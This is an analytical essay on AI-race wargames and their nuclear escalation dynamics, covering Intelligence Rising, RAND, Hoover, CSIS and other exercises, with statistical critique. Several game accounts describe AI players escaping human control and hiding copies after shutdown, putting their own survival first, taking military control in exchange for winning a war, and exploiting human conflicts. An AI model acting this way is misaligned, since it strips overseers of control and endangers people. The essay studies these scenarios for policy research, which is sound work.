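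The results mention nuclear weapons only once. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list several ways an imbalance of hard power led to trouble, such as troop deployments and the use of autonomous weapons, and add that players used nuclear weapons "in a few games". They don't publish counts of nuclear use, threats or alerts. They also don't say which side used the weapons first, whether the use was tactical or strategic, or how the other side replied. The paper doesn't link these games to the attacks by runners-up, so a leader defending its project could have been responsible for some of the nuclear use.

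Three games out of 43 would be 7 percent, and six would be 14 percent. Even if players used nuclear weapons in exactly three of 43 independent games, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 19 percent. And these games were not fully independent, because the same three people ran them and compared notes.

War over Taiwan seems to have been more common than nuclear war. In around a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly for its chips, and seized the plants. These invasions slowed American companies but usually didn't decide the game. In the facilitators' example of a Chinese blockade, the United States responded and global stability fell, but the escalation stayed contained. Players may have held back because both countries had nuclear weapons, or the facilitators may have kept these wars small to keep the game focused on AI.

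The facilitators place more of the nuclear risk late in the game and connect it with theft. Stealing a rival's algorithms or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI) was one of the most common moves. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in AI while the other led in cyber power. If the second bloc stole the first one's system on the final turn, the race was even again, and the team that had thought it was winning had no time to adjust. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider such thefts among the most likely triggers of a full conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race. This is their judgment, and they don't describe a game in which a theft led to nuclear use.

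Military build-ups caused less instability than cyber build-ups. The facilitators suggest this is because teams built up military power in public but could build up cyber power in secret. Many players also felt that a cyberattack broke fewer norms than a military one. If visibility explains the difference, a public nuclear alert might be less dangerous than a secret attack on a command system, though the facilitators did not test this.

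In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, the facilitator could privately ask each team whether it was complying. Usually at least one was cheating, which could lead to cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes. Games in which players portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically often reached last-minute negotiations, but these usually failed to satisfy both governments.

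The firmest finding about war is that military conflict never improved the endgame. It destroyed data centers, led to the loss of AI researchers and safety research, and gave the survivors a strong reason to deploy before they were ready. This is plausible, but the facilitators decided how a war affected AI development, so the result partly reflects what they already believed. A facilitator who thought advanced AI was very dangerous could argue that bombing data centers delays it, and might have reported that some of the same wars helped.

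TIME's Paris session suggests how much a facilitator can steer a game. After the opening crisis over Taiwan, breakthroughs put human-level AI within reach by 2027, and no team spent anything that turn on safety research. Gruetzemacher, the moderator, told the players that an AI catastrophe was only a matter of time, if they could avoid all-out war first. TIME reports no such war and doesn't explain how the crisis ended. One team deployed a model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model escaped human control and wiped out humanity. Gruetzemacher wanted players to leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong", a goal that gives a facilitator little reason to let a game end in an uneventful stalemate.

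### A war that stopped short of nuclear use

A game in Berkeley in November 2024 provides much more detail about a nuclear decision. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, helped organize it at The Curve, a conference that brought together people from AI companies, AI safety groups and national security. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, host Nathan Labenz describes taking part in the game.

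The game lasted four hours and covered the year 2027. At the start, the best AI could do the work of an ordinary office employee, and by the end it was more powerful than humans. China's AI was slightly weaker at every stage, partly because China had fewer chips. Labenz played the AI companies' safety teams, the public, and the press. He asked the player running OpenAI for a speed limit on AI progress and threatened to go to Congress if he didn't get one. The player refused because China might overtake them. Labenz blew the whistle, and Congress formed a committee that did very little.

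The Chinese government then realized that it was a step behind and would soon have no options left. Fighting broke out over Taiwan, ships sank, and chip plants went offline. Each player estimated the chance of an American victory, and a dice roll based on the average decided who was winning. The players thought the odds were about even, despite America's lead in AI. Eventually the president turned to the AI for help. It offered to win the war in return for control of the military, and the president agreed. The AI then won so decisively that everyone could see China would lose if the war went on.

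Nobody had used a nuclear weapon, and China still had its arsenal. According to Labenz, the Chinese government could either escalate to nuclear use or accept a peace that let it save face, and it accepted the peace. The players then learned that the AI was mostly benign, which a secret dice roll had determined at the start.

Fear of falling behind drove China into a conventional war with a nuclear-armed rival, but China didn't use nuclear weapons when it lost. The Cognitive Revolution doesn't report why the player chose peace. The player may have feared American retaliation, or may have seen that China still had something to lose, since the settlement was less than a total defeat. China's arsenal may also have kept the United States from demanding more. And the four hours were nearly over, so a peace deal may have been a convenient way to finish.

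Labenz mentions no nuclear alert, threat or change of doctrine by either side. A real government in China's position could, for example, have sent its mobile missiles out of their garrisons and waited to see whether Washington offered better terms. If the players considered only peace and nuclear attack, the game left out such moves.

It is also unclear whether the AI's command of the American military included nuclear weapons. Earlier that month, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use them. In the game, the president handed the armed forces to the AI during a war, believing there was no other choice. An agreement like Biden and Xi's could therefore be hardest to keep during a war, when it is most needed.

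### Missile strikes on data centers

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the forecast, AI takes over more and more AI research and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. The project's tabletop exercises start from the same premise and let players look for other endings. One participant plays the AI. When Adler played it, dice rolls determined that it wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

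The project also runs variants that change how competent a government is. In one, the American government was unusually capable and worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause development, and humans won easily. Another variant gave these qualities to China, which regarded both American dominance and human extinction as unacceptable. The AIs won that game easily. China could not persuade the United States to stop, because it had nothing to offer a country leading the race that wasn't worried about losing control of its AI. China also had little time, since the scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence.

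At one point in the China variant, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centers and with them much of the world's computing power. The public description of the game doesn't identify who fired the missiles, and it mentions no nuclear alert or threat in reply. It does describe an effect on Taiwan, which some invented numbers can illustrate. If the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan's factories add 3 units a month, they add 3 percent. If missiles destroy 80 units, one month of Taiwan's production equals 15 percent of what is left. In this way, a strike on data centers could make Taiwan more valuable and move the fighting to where American and Chinese forces are most likely to meet.

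The strikes also depended on the assumption that conventional weapons could destroy so many targets, which Mazarr doubts. If the facilitator had shared this doubt, the missiles would have failed, and the attacker would have had to accept the failure or consider escalating further. Generous rulings about conventional weapons can keep a game below the nuclear threshold because players get what they want without crossing it.

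Kokotajlo thought afterward that China could have been bolder in pushing for a deal early on. The trailing side can take risks in negotiation as well as in war. It might even use a nuclear alert to get the leading side to negotiate, much as the Soviet Union used its hints in 1969.

Because the AI is a player in these exercises, the two governments may also have a common enemy. An online essay, *Could a Single Rogue AI Destroy Humanity*, describes another game, whose players included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI openly went rogue, and the world's governments worked together to unplug the servers. This took a few months, and by then a copy was hiding on computers elsewhere. The humans lost, but governments that are busy shutting down the same AI have less reason to threaten each other. But an AI player can also benefit from conflict between humans. In the China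 variant, the AIs used such conflicts to advance their own goals, and a nuclear crisis would give an AI adviser many opportunities to do the same.

### How the end of the game affects restraint

Many of the worst moments in Intelligence Rising came near the end, and the rules may be partly to blame. Restraint usually pays because there will be a tomorrow, and a game's last turn has none. Suppose a team earns 3 points a turn if both sides show restraint. A surprise attack earns it 5 points once, but both sides then stay hostile and earn 1 point a turn. Let *d* be the chance that there will be another turn. Restraint is the better choice if

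3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*)

which simplifies to *d* ≥ 0.5. If both teams know that this is the last turn, *d* is 0, and attacking earns 5 points instead of 3. Teams that see this coming also have less reason to show restraint on the turn before.

The effect could be especially strong with nuclear weapons because so much of the harm comes later. Survivors of a nuclear war would have to live with ruined cities and failed harvests, but players stop when the game ends. In Intelligence Rising, teams also choose their moves at the same time, so the victim of a nuclear strike on the final turn has no chance to retaliate. The facilitator can describe the retaliation, but the attacker never has to keep playing against an angry opponent. The rules include outcomes in which everybody loses, which should discourage a nuclear attack, but a team that already expects to lose gives up very little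 by causing one.

A deadline also discourages signals such as alerts and threats, because they are useful only if a team has time to wait for the other side's reaction. On the last turn, a team might as well attack or give up, so a deadline may lead to more nuclear use.

These last-minute attacks may still be realistic. A government that expects a rival to have superintelligence next month might feel that it is on its last turn. The existing games can't separate this motive from the effect of the game's time limit, because both occur at once. Designers could separate them fairly easily. The facilitator could roll a die after every turn to decide whether the game continues, so that nobody knows which turn is the last. Or the teams could keep playing for two turns after the first deployment and face the consequences of their actions. If the attacks became rare under these rules, the time limit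 had probably caused many of the earlier ones.

The length of a turn can also affect how often nuclear alerts appear. The most dangerous part of the Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days, less than 2 percent of a two-year turn in Intelligence Rising. A player at this scale is likely to think about treaties and chip factories, and a week-long alert hardly seems worth one of two policy actions. Even in the AI Futures Project's exercises, where a round covers a few months, a whole nuclear crisis could begin and end between two moves. The rare mentions of nuclear alerts in these games are therefore weak evidence of how often real governments would use them.

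### Who decides what a strike does, and who plays

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising acknowledge that they steer the story, both openly and unintentionally. Nuclear moves give them unusual influence because the rules barely cover such moves. The game scores hard power as a single number that covers tanks, aircraft carriers and nuclear missiles, but a state with weak conventional forces can still have a secure second-strike capability. A low score might make such a state look helpless, and its players could then panic and attack, or the leading team could decide that it is safe to bully them. A facilitator who knows a lot about nuclear forces can correct this impression, but the three facilitators' degrees are in philosophy of science, computer science and information systems.

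Letting the players estimate the odds, as in the Berkeley game, takes some of this power away from the facilitator, but the results then depend on what the players believe about war. Players who expect AI to transform warfare might give a disarming first strike good odds, while submarine officers probably wouldn't.

Most of the players knew more about AI than about war. In at least 25 of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement whose members often see AI as a threat to human survival. The other clients included AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and student groups. No client is listed as a government or a military, although three are listed as "other".

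Players who worry about AI safety probably expect a lead in AI to be decisive, which makes attacking the leader more attractive. Some think losing control of AI would be worse than a nuclear war, because a nuclear war would leave survivors, so they might accept a higher risk of nuclear war to stop an unsafe system. But they have also thought a lot about catastrophes, and many want international agreements, so they may try harder than most to resolve the crisis peacefully. Nobody has compared them with other players in the same scenario, so it is hard to know which tendency is stronger.

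China's behavior in these games is also largely what Western players imagined it would be. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain and seven in the United States, and none in China. The facilitators found that many players were more comfortable in Western roles. Players tended to portray China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, which may or may not be accurate. Those who have never read China's no-first-use pledge could easily break it without realizing that this was unusual, or overlook the alerts that Chinese doctrine does allow.

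## Exercises with officials and national security staff

Open-ended games played mainly by AI specialists are weak evidence of how a president's advisers would behave. A few other exercises have included current and former officials. This is useful because, according to an article in War on the Rocks, players bring professional beliefs and attitudes to risk that might never come up in an interview. But most of these exercises gave the officials no live opponent, and the published accounts contain very few nuclear moves.

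### How RAND's Day After AGI exercises work

Girven, who works on RAND's Day After AGI series, counted 52 sessions in about a year, covering nine crisis scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, which works out to about 13 players a session and at most nine minutes of speaking time each.

A facilitator acts as the National Security Advisor, and the players take the other seats on the Principals Committee. They represent their departments' interests but don't have to imitate the actual department heads. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss options that their "staff" has prepared. In the second turn the crisis develops, usually getting worse, and they discuss it again. Notetakers record the arguments, and RAND's analysts then look for questions the players couldn't answer and capabilities they wished they had.

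RAND wants to prepare governments for such crises, not to predict what they will do, so an analyst listing missing capabilities for its reports has little reason to count how many players wanted to put bombers on alert. The prepared options also affect whether nuclear forces come up. If none of the options involves them, a player has to raise the subject unprompted and spend some of those nine minutes on it.

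RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* notes that researchers had used "The Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation before adapting them to information warfare. RAND has since used this format in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials acting as a cabinet. France has its own nuclear weapons, so a French cabinet facing an AI crisis could consider nuclear signaling.

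### Two Moonshots

RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. The players begin with intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for direct government support because its system has passed a performance threshold that the company regards as AGI.

Both claims are hard to check. China's program might really take five years, and a company that wants government help has a reason to overstate what its system can do. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. Players also debated what was holding American companies back, and they often favored more investment and looser energy rules. One idea was to let the companies use classified data.

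Players who expected a lasting first-mover advantage were more ready to consider options that could undermine "strategic and crisis stability" with China. A crisis is stable when neither side sees a benefit in attacking first, including with nuclear weapons if both sides have them. These players were therefore more willing to accept some added danger of war to avoid losing an AI lead, as the simple inequality for a trailing state would predict.

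Jim Mitre of RAND has described one advantage that AGI might give as a "splendid first cyber strike" (The Washington Times, 2025). In Cold War strategy, a splendid first strike was one that destroyed the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could use them. An official who thinks of AGI in these terms is already applying the logic of a nuclear surprise attack, even if nobody has mentioned nuclear weapons.

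The Two Moonshots sessions don't show that the players' beliefs caused their choices, because players weren't randomly assigned to believe in a lasting advantage. A player who was already hawkish about China might have adopted the belief because it supported their existing views. RAND's summary also doesn't give the number of players on each side or list the options they considered dangerous, which could have ranged from subsidies to sabotage.

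Players also disagreed about the technology itself. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or slowing down China's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an entente with China. Their fear of the technology drew them toward cooperation, whereas in the worked example earlier, the same fear made an attack on the rival's project more attractive. The difference may be that a player who fears all advanced AI gains little from destroying China's project while an American one continues.

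Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage also wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures are slow, but they give the State Department or an intelligence officer a chance to ask how China would interpret a move, which might not be discussed otherwise.

RAND's summary mentions no nuclear alert, threat or change of doctrine. The only sign of nuclear risk is the players' concern about stability, which seems to have restrained some of them more than others.

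### Robot Insurgency

Another of the scenarios brought the players much closer to deciding whether to retaliate militarily. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that began in the spring of 2025. A cyberattack hits autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

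In every session the players asked whether China was behind the attack, and almost everything else depended on the answer. They regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war that would call for an assertive response to preempt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. They wanted China in a broad coalition if terrorists were responsible, and they wanted its help to lock down networks within days if the attacker was a rogue AI. A government could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

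A group that chose to mobilize would have sent China a very strong signal for the wrong reason. But the second turn, as Smith and colleagues summarize it, includes no Chinese reaction to the committee's first-turn decision. Players who had sent aircraft carriers toward Taiwan would learn that they had blamed the wrong party, but not whether China had put its missiles on alert in the meantime.

Smith and colleagues mention no nuclear forces, alerts or threats, but the players asked for "flexible deterrence options" to keep China and other states from exploiting the crisis. In American military planning, a flexible deterrent option is a prepared step, such as deploying ships or raising readiness, meant to discourage an opponent. Bomber movements could qualify, but Smith and colleagues don't say what the players had in mind.

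The players also considered ways to attack the rogue AI, from cutting off an infected data center to electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics with a burst of energy. Small non-nuclear devices can do this at short range. To affect a whole region, a state would have to explode a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere, and Chinese and Russian radar operators would see the missile that carried it. The report doesn't specify which kind of weapon the players meant. If they meant nuclear ones, they were discussing crossing the nuclear threshold without any human enemy, a case for which ordinary deterrence theory offers little guidance.

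The absence of an explicit nuclear discussion supports only limited conclusions. The 26 deaths probably fall far short of the extreme circumstances in which American policy allows a nuclear response. In the second turn the damage is much worse, but there is no government to retaliate against. The players may have seen no use for nuclear weapons, which would be sensible. Or they may have discussed them in passing, and the analysts missed it because they were looking for other things.

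Officials were also a minority of the players. Of the 50 people in the four sessions, seven were current or former government principals, ten were government staff, and 33 were analysts, most of them from RAND or similar organizations. Only one session consisted entirely of people with government experience, and the report doesn't compare it with the rest. RAND invited officials mainly from offices that dealt with AI or had broad national security duties. A few were military officers, but experts on AI policy may never have taken part in a nuclear exercise.

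### A ship's AI opens fire

The Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, has run games in which players decide how much of a military crisis to hand over to AI. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing one in Washington in the fall of 2025 with a bipartisan group of staffers and China specialists. Keating's group played vice chairs of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and advised Xi Jinping.

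In the scenario, the United States announces a package of missiles for Taiwan. China responds with huge military exercises, and an American aircraft carrier arrives with Australian and Japanese forces. After a Chinese maritime militia fires on an American helicopter, a Chinese naval commander asks for permission to switch on a new AI hub. The hub can coordinate the defenses of every Chinese ship in the area, tell friends from enemies, and fire at threats. It has never been in combat, and it was 95 percent accurate in tests.

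If the 95 percent figure is the hub's accuracy for each ship or aircraft, and 20 of them are nearby, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Every group in the game insisted that a human must give the final order to fire, and none relaxed this rule as the crisis got worse.

A few days later the system malfunctioned, fired on an American ship anyway and killed several of its crew. American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy. Chinese intelligence indicated that Donald Trump was close to announcing an alliance with Taiwan and basing troops there. The United States and China were on the brink of war, but Keating mentions no nuclear alert or threat from either.

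The malfunction was scripted, so the game can't show how often such systems would fail. It puts the players in the position of a government that has to explain an attack it didn't order. An apology alone is weak evidence, because a government that had planned the attack would also call it an accident. China could make its explanation more believable by making a concession, such as withdrawing its ships or letting foreign experts inspect the hub. Keating doesn't report whether any group tried this.

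Handing control to a machine can also be a signal. Keating recounts a thought experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, in which Kennedy enforces the blockade of Cuba with a system that fires on any Soviet ship that tries to cross it. If Soviet leaders believed that the system wouldn't wait for orders, they might be more likely to turn back, much as a driver can win a game of chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The threat works only if the other side knows that control has been given up. The Hoover players gave up this kind of threat in return for human control, which they then lost under the game's script.

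RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame, held before the current AI race began, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. The researchers also suspected that allies would find unmanned forces less reassuring than soldiers, because a state risks less by sending machines.

The Hoover scenario doesn't give either side a decisive AI lead, and such a lead could be more dangerous than a malfunction. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told Keating that if America used AI so much better than China that it could win a war over Taiwan quickly, China would feel pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. The Berkeley game created almost exactly this situation, and the player representing China accepted peace instead. One player's choice at the end of a four-hour game is weak evidence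 against Acton's prediction, but the prediction is also untested.

### AI and nuclear command

The 2018 exercise Red Horizon came much closer to nuclear use, though apparently by accident. A crashed computer left an AI program in charge of the American arsenal. The exercise is designed for senior leaders from government, the military and industry. Up to 70 of them join American, Chinese, Russian or NATO teams, each with its own confidential briefing, while dozens of specialists run the communications and combat software.

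The AI program was meant to win, and it chose a massive first strike on Russia and China. According to the Davis Center, every American missile submarine surfaced and began its countdown, and a clock on the main screen showed 50 seconds. Real missile submarines launch underwater, so the surfacing was a quirk of the software. It would all have been an unmistakable signal, but the Russian and Chinese teams saw none of it, so neither raised its alert or launched first.

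A real government might be tempted to keep such an accident secret, as the American team did, because admitting that it had lost control of its arsenal would be humiliating. But a rival that had noticed some of the submarines would then receive no explanation. Although the Red Horizon teams faced real opponents, unlike teams in a cabinet exercise, their play produced no evidence about how a rival would respond to the most alarming nuclear signal in any of these exercises.

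A tabletop exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group based in the San Francisco Bay Area, started much earlier in the process, with the decision whether to put AI into nuclear command systems. The US State Department's arms control bureau sponsored the project. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, describe how experts on AI, nuclear command and conflict acted as national security advisers to a leader in a world of four fictional countries. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.)

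The stakes rose with each round. The players first decided whether to adopt AI and then whether to match a rival that had adopted it. In later rounds, many sources of data were merged into one stream, an algorithm used that stream to advise on decisions, and an enemy attacked the algorithm. In the last round, the AI also helped choose targets.

Players trusted human advice more than advice from a machine. Some pointed out that officials have practice in judging how much to doubt a human intelligence report, but not how much to doubt an algorithm. They worried that an enemy had poisoned the data by inserting false examples to corrupt the AI's conclusions. They also complained that they had no comprehensive accuracy statistics.

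Even good accuracy statistics could mislead them. Suppose an AI warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of days without one. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 10,000, an alarm means that the chance of a real attack is

0.0001 × 0.99 / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 1 percent.

If a rival has just put its forces on alert and leaders already think the chance of an attack today is 5 percent, the same alarm raises their estimate to about 84 percent. A nuclear alert can therefore make the other side's false alarms more believable, even if the alert was only meant as a warning. Officials who rely on AI for early warning would have an extra reason to be careful with alerts.

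The clearest signal in this exercise was meant to reassure the adversary. Some players wanted to treat the AI systems as demonstrations and say that they were still in research and development. The exercise had no opposing team, so it didn't test whether an adversary would believe this. Players were also willing to leave the systems on during a crisis to learn how well they worked, and an adversary that discovered one running during a nuclear crisis would probably conclude that the reassurance was a lie. Some players also wanted to move money from AI research to conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems. This might make their own decisions safer, but a rival would see a nuclear build-up.

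The players also disagreed about two fictional algorithms. They had few objections to CasX, which was supposed to limit casualties, but many to DialY, which estimated the risk of escalation. DialY would have advised them on how an opponent would react, which the exercise couldn't test. Some thought it would be more suitable if it were used for non-nuclear operations or if it suggested ways to reduce the risk.

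Wehsener and colleagues don't report a nuclear launch or a count of nuclear threats. They credit the AI researchers present with asking the right questions, and think policymakers without technical knowledge would probably have produced very different results. A real committee in a nuclear crisis might well be made up of such policymakers.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an AI error brought the American military close to a confrontation with China. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report wrongly warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported on CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to four anonymous CNN sources cited in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked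 intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

The mistake began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce the report, according to Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026). Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

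The Hoover players tried to prevent an AI disaster by insisting on a human order to fire. In the real case, humans controlled every weapon, but AI had helped supply the reason to use force, which a rule about who gives the order does not address. The distrust of machines in the command-and-control exercise might not help either, because those players knew which advice came from an algorithm, while an officer reading a finished intelligence report may not know whether the analyst used AI to write it. In the real case, however, somebody caught the error in time, which no player in the Hoover game had the chance to do.

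Biddle's title goes further than the evidence. A boarding would have been a serious incident, but a similar one in 1993 didn't lead to war. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious and demanded an apology but didn't get one. Bad intelligence about Chinese cargo predates language models, though AI may make it more frequent or harder to spot. The 2026 operation never took place, so nobody knows whether China, with a far stronger navy and nuclear arsenal than in 1993, would have limited itself to protests.

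### Signals with nobody to receive them

For a nuclear signal to work, the rival has to notice it, understand it as the sender intended, and decide to back down. Suppose the chances of these steps are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, each assuming that the previous ones have happened. The signal then works 27 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5). In a one-sided exercise, researchers can observe only whether the advisers would send the signal.

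A president's advisers could recommend an alert to frighten China, or to protect the bombers in the hope that China won't mind. Their debate can reveal these motives, who objected and why, and whether the advisers agree on what their own signal means. A facilitator could also have each player write down, before the discussion, how China would interpret the recommended action. If half expected it to calm Beijing and half expected the opposite, RAND would have found an important disagreement without needing a Chinese team.

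A bigger problem is that China doesn't respond to the players' signals. An official who recommends an alert and then sees the game move on to the next briefing may remember alerts as fairly harmless. RAND could write a Chinese response into the second turn, but players would then be learning what RAND's scenario writers believe about China.

Even a computer opponent can change a game considerably by reacting to the players. On July 21, 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran a cyber exercise with members of two House committees. The politicians played the American government in a Taiwan crisis, and an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how each side divided a limited supply of tokens among ten possible targets. The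 agent began by disrupting West Coast ports for three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, it targeted the commercial software that shippers depend on, and later tried to corrupt the data used to route cargo.

The account includes no nuclear move, and a game about allocating tokens among ports and railways has no obvious place for one. But CSIS points out that a port shutdown would leave American leaders unsure whether Beijing was signaling, preparing for war or already attacking. Unlike the players in Two Moonshots, the committee members faced an adversary that studied their choices. A program trained on past cyberattacks may predict the next one fairly well, but it has much less data on nuclear alerts because China has been in very few nuclear crises.

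A less demanding method would be to run the same scenario twice. The first committee would make its decisions as usual, and the researchers would list only what Chinese intelligence could plausibly observe, such as bombers leaving a base or a sudden order for an AI company to move its servers. A week later, a second group acting as China's leaders would see this list and decide what the Americans were doing. The two groups would never have to meet, so officials with little time to spare could still take part for only two hours. Ideally some of the second group would be Chinese, because the Hoover game and RAND's committees both relied on people in Washington to guess what Chinese leaders would think.

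## Controlled games that vary a rival's AI or cyber capability

In early 2023, the CSIS Futures Lab ran one scenario as a randomized experiment with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. One group knew how far a nuclear-armed rival had built AI into its armed forces and government, and the other group didn't.

### A rival whose AI is unknown

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a game in which players advised a fictional country called Green State. Its ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Both Green and Purple had a second-strike capability. CSIS invented the countries so that players' opinions of China or Russia would matter less.

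CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups read the same account of the crisis and the military balance, and only the intelligence on Purple's AI differed. One group learned that Purple's AI was roughly equal to Green's, while the other learned that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. Purple's moves followed a script and became more violent each round, whatever the players did.

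In the first round, each player picked three responses to the crisis from a menu of 24. The menu had six diplomatic, six informational, six military and six economic options, graded from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe). CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the kinds of response they chose or in their average severity. Both groups wanted more surveillance of Purple but worried that Purple's AI might mistake it for preparations to attack. The group that knew less about Purple's AI put more effort into diplomacy and considered moving ships and aircraft away from Purple to show that it wanted to de-escalate.

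The two groups spread their choices across the grades differently, which the averages don't show. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest grade ten times, and the others chose it four times. Grade 3 made up 36 percent of the choices in the first group and 60 percent in the second. CSIS thinks the players in the second group were probing Purple to find out what it could do. The gap at grade 3 could also be due to chance. It would be near the usual threshold for statistical significance in a test that counted every choice separately, but each player's three choices aren't independent, and with six grades to compare, one could easily stand out by chance.

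In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four Green military advisers and up to 20 Orange personnel. The players had to recommend a military response and name the part of Purple's military network it should hit: sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making systems or weapons. They also rated the risk of nuclear escalation from 1 to 6. The groups didn't differ significantly in their targets or ratings, and both expected Purple to answer with limited conventional strikes.

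The third round brought nuclear forces into the game. Purple used conventional weapons against Green's intelligence satellites, its early-warning radars, the airfields where it kept most of its bombers, and ports that supported its submarines. Green lost a tenth of its air and naval forces. Purple then threatened to widen its attacks, possibly with nuclear weapons, if Green struck again. Green's leaders could easily have seen this as the start of a disarming strike.

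Both groups struck back anyway, with conventional weapons. Players who knew about Purple's AI preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out. The others recommended a heavier attack, which they hoped would shock Purple into stopping. This was the only statistically significant difference in the experiment. Ratings of the nuclear risk were again similar, although the group that knew more about Purple's AI talked more about a limited nuclear strike. The exercise asked for a military response and gave players little opportunity to back down, so the game doesn't show that Purple's nuclear threat failed to deter.

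The players' choice of targets in the last two rounds also affects the nuclear risk. Those who knew about Purple's AI leaned toward attacking its decision-making systems, to slow the war enough for people to keep up. They were warier of attacking its data-processing centers, which often share a site with power and telephone networks, because an attack could kill civilians and provoke a much larger response. Players who didn't know how Purple used its AI leaned toward attacking its weapons, though the difference wasn't significant. An attack on decision-making systems could blind Purple's leaders, and CSIS warns that it might set off an automatic launch system like the Soviet dead hand. An attack on Purple's weapons could accidentally destroy any nuclear forces kept at the same bases.

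### Why 29 players are too few

CSIS concluded that AI capabilities had "no observable effect on strategy". That is true of what it observed, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect.

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually want it to be at least 80 percent. Suppose the two groups had 14 and 15 players. With a test at the usual 5 percent level, the smallest difference between their averages that CSIS could detect 80 percent of the time would be about

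2.8 × √(1/14 + 1/15) ≈ 1.04 standard deviations.

The standard deviation measures how much individual players' answers typically vary. By a common convention, an effect of half a standard deviation is moderate and one of 0.8 is large. This experiment could reliably detect only effects larger than 0.8, and it had about a one in four chance of detecting a moderate effect. Even if the two groups had produced the same average, the 95 percent confidence interval would have run from about −0.75 to +0.75 standard deviations, so the experiment could not have ruled out a moderate effect in either direction. CSIS would have needed about 64 players in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a moderate effect.

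These figures are optimistic because players who discuss a crisis in the same room influence one another, so their answers are not independent. One persuasive player, such as a retired general, could account for much of the difference between two rooms. If *m* people share a room and their answers have a correlation of *r*, the effective sample size is the number of players divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With seven people to a room and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.2, and 29 players provide only as much information as 13 independent ones.

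The one significant result also deserves some suspicion. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If AI knowledge had no effect on any of them and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. Small experiments also tend to overestimate the real effects they detect, because only large differences reach significance. It is plausible that ignorance of a rival's AI leads to heavier conventional attacks, and another team should repeat the test with more players.

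CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations, and it suggests versions in which the rival has no AI or has better AI than the players do. The version with better AI would be especially useful here, because the 2023 experiment varied what players knew about a rival's AI, but no players were told that the rival was ahead. But a typical analytical wargame costs the US government hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, according to CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*.

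### A secret weapon against nuclear command

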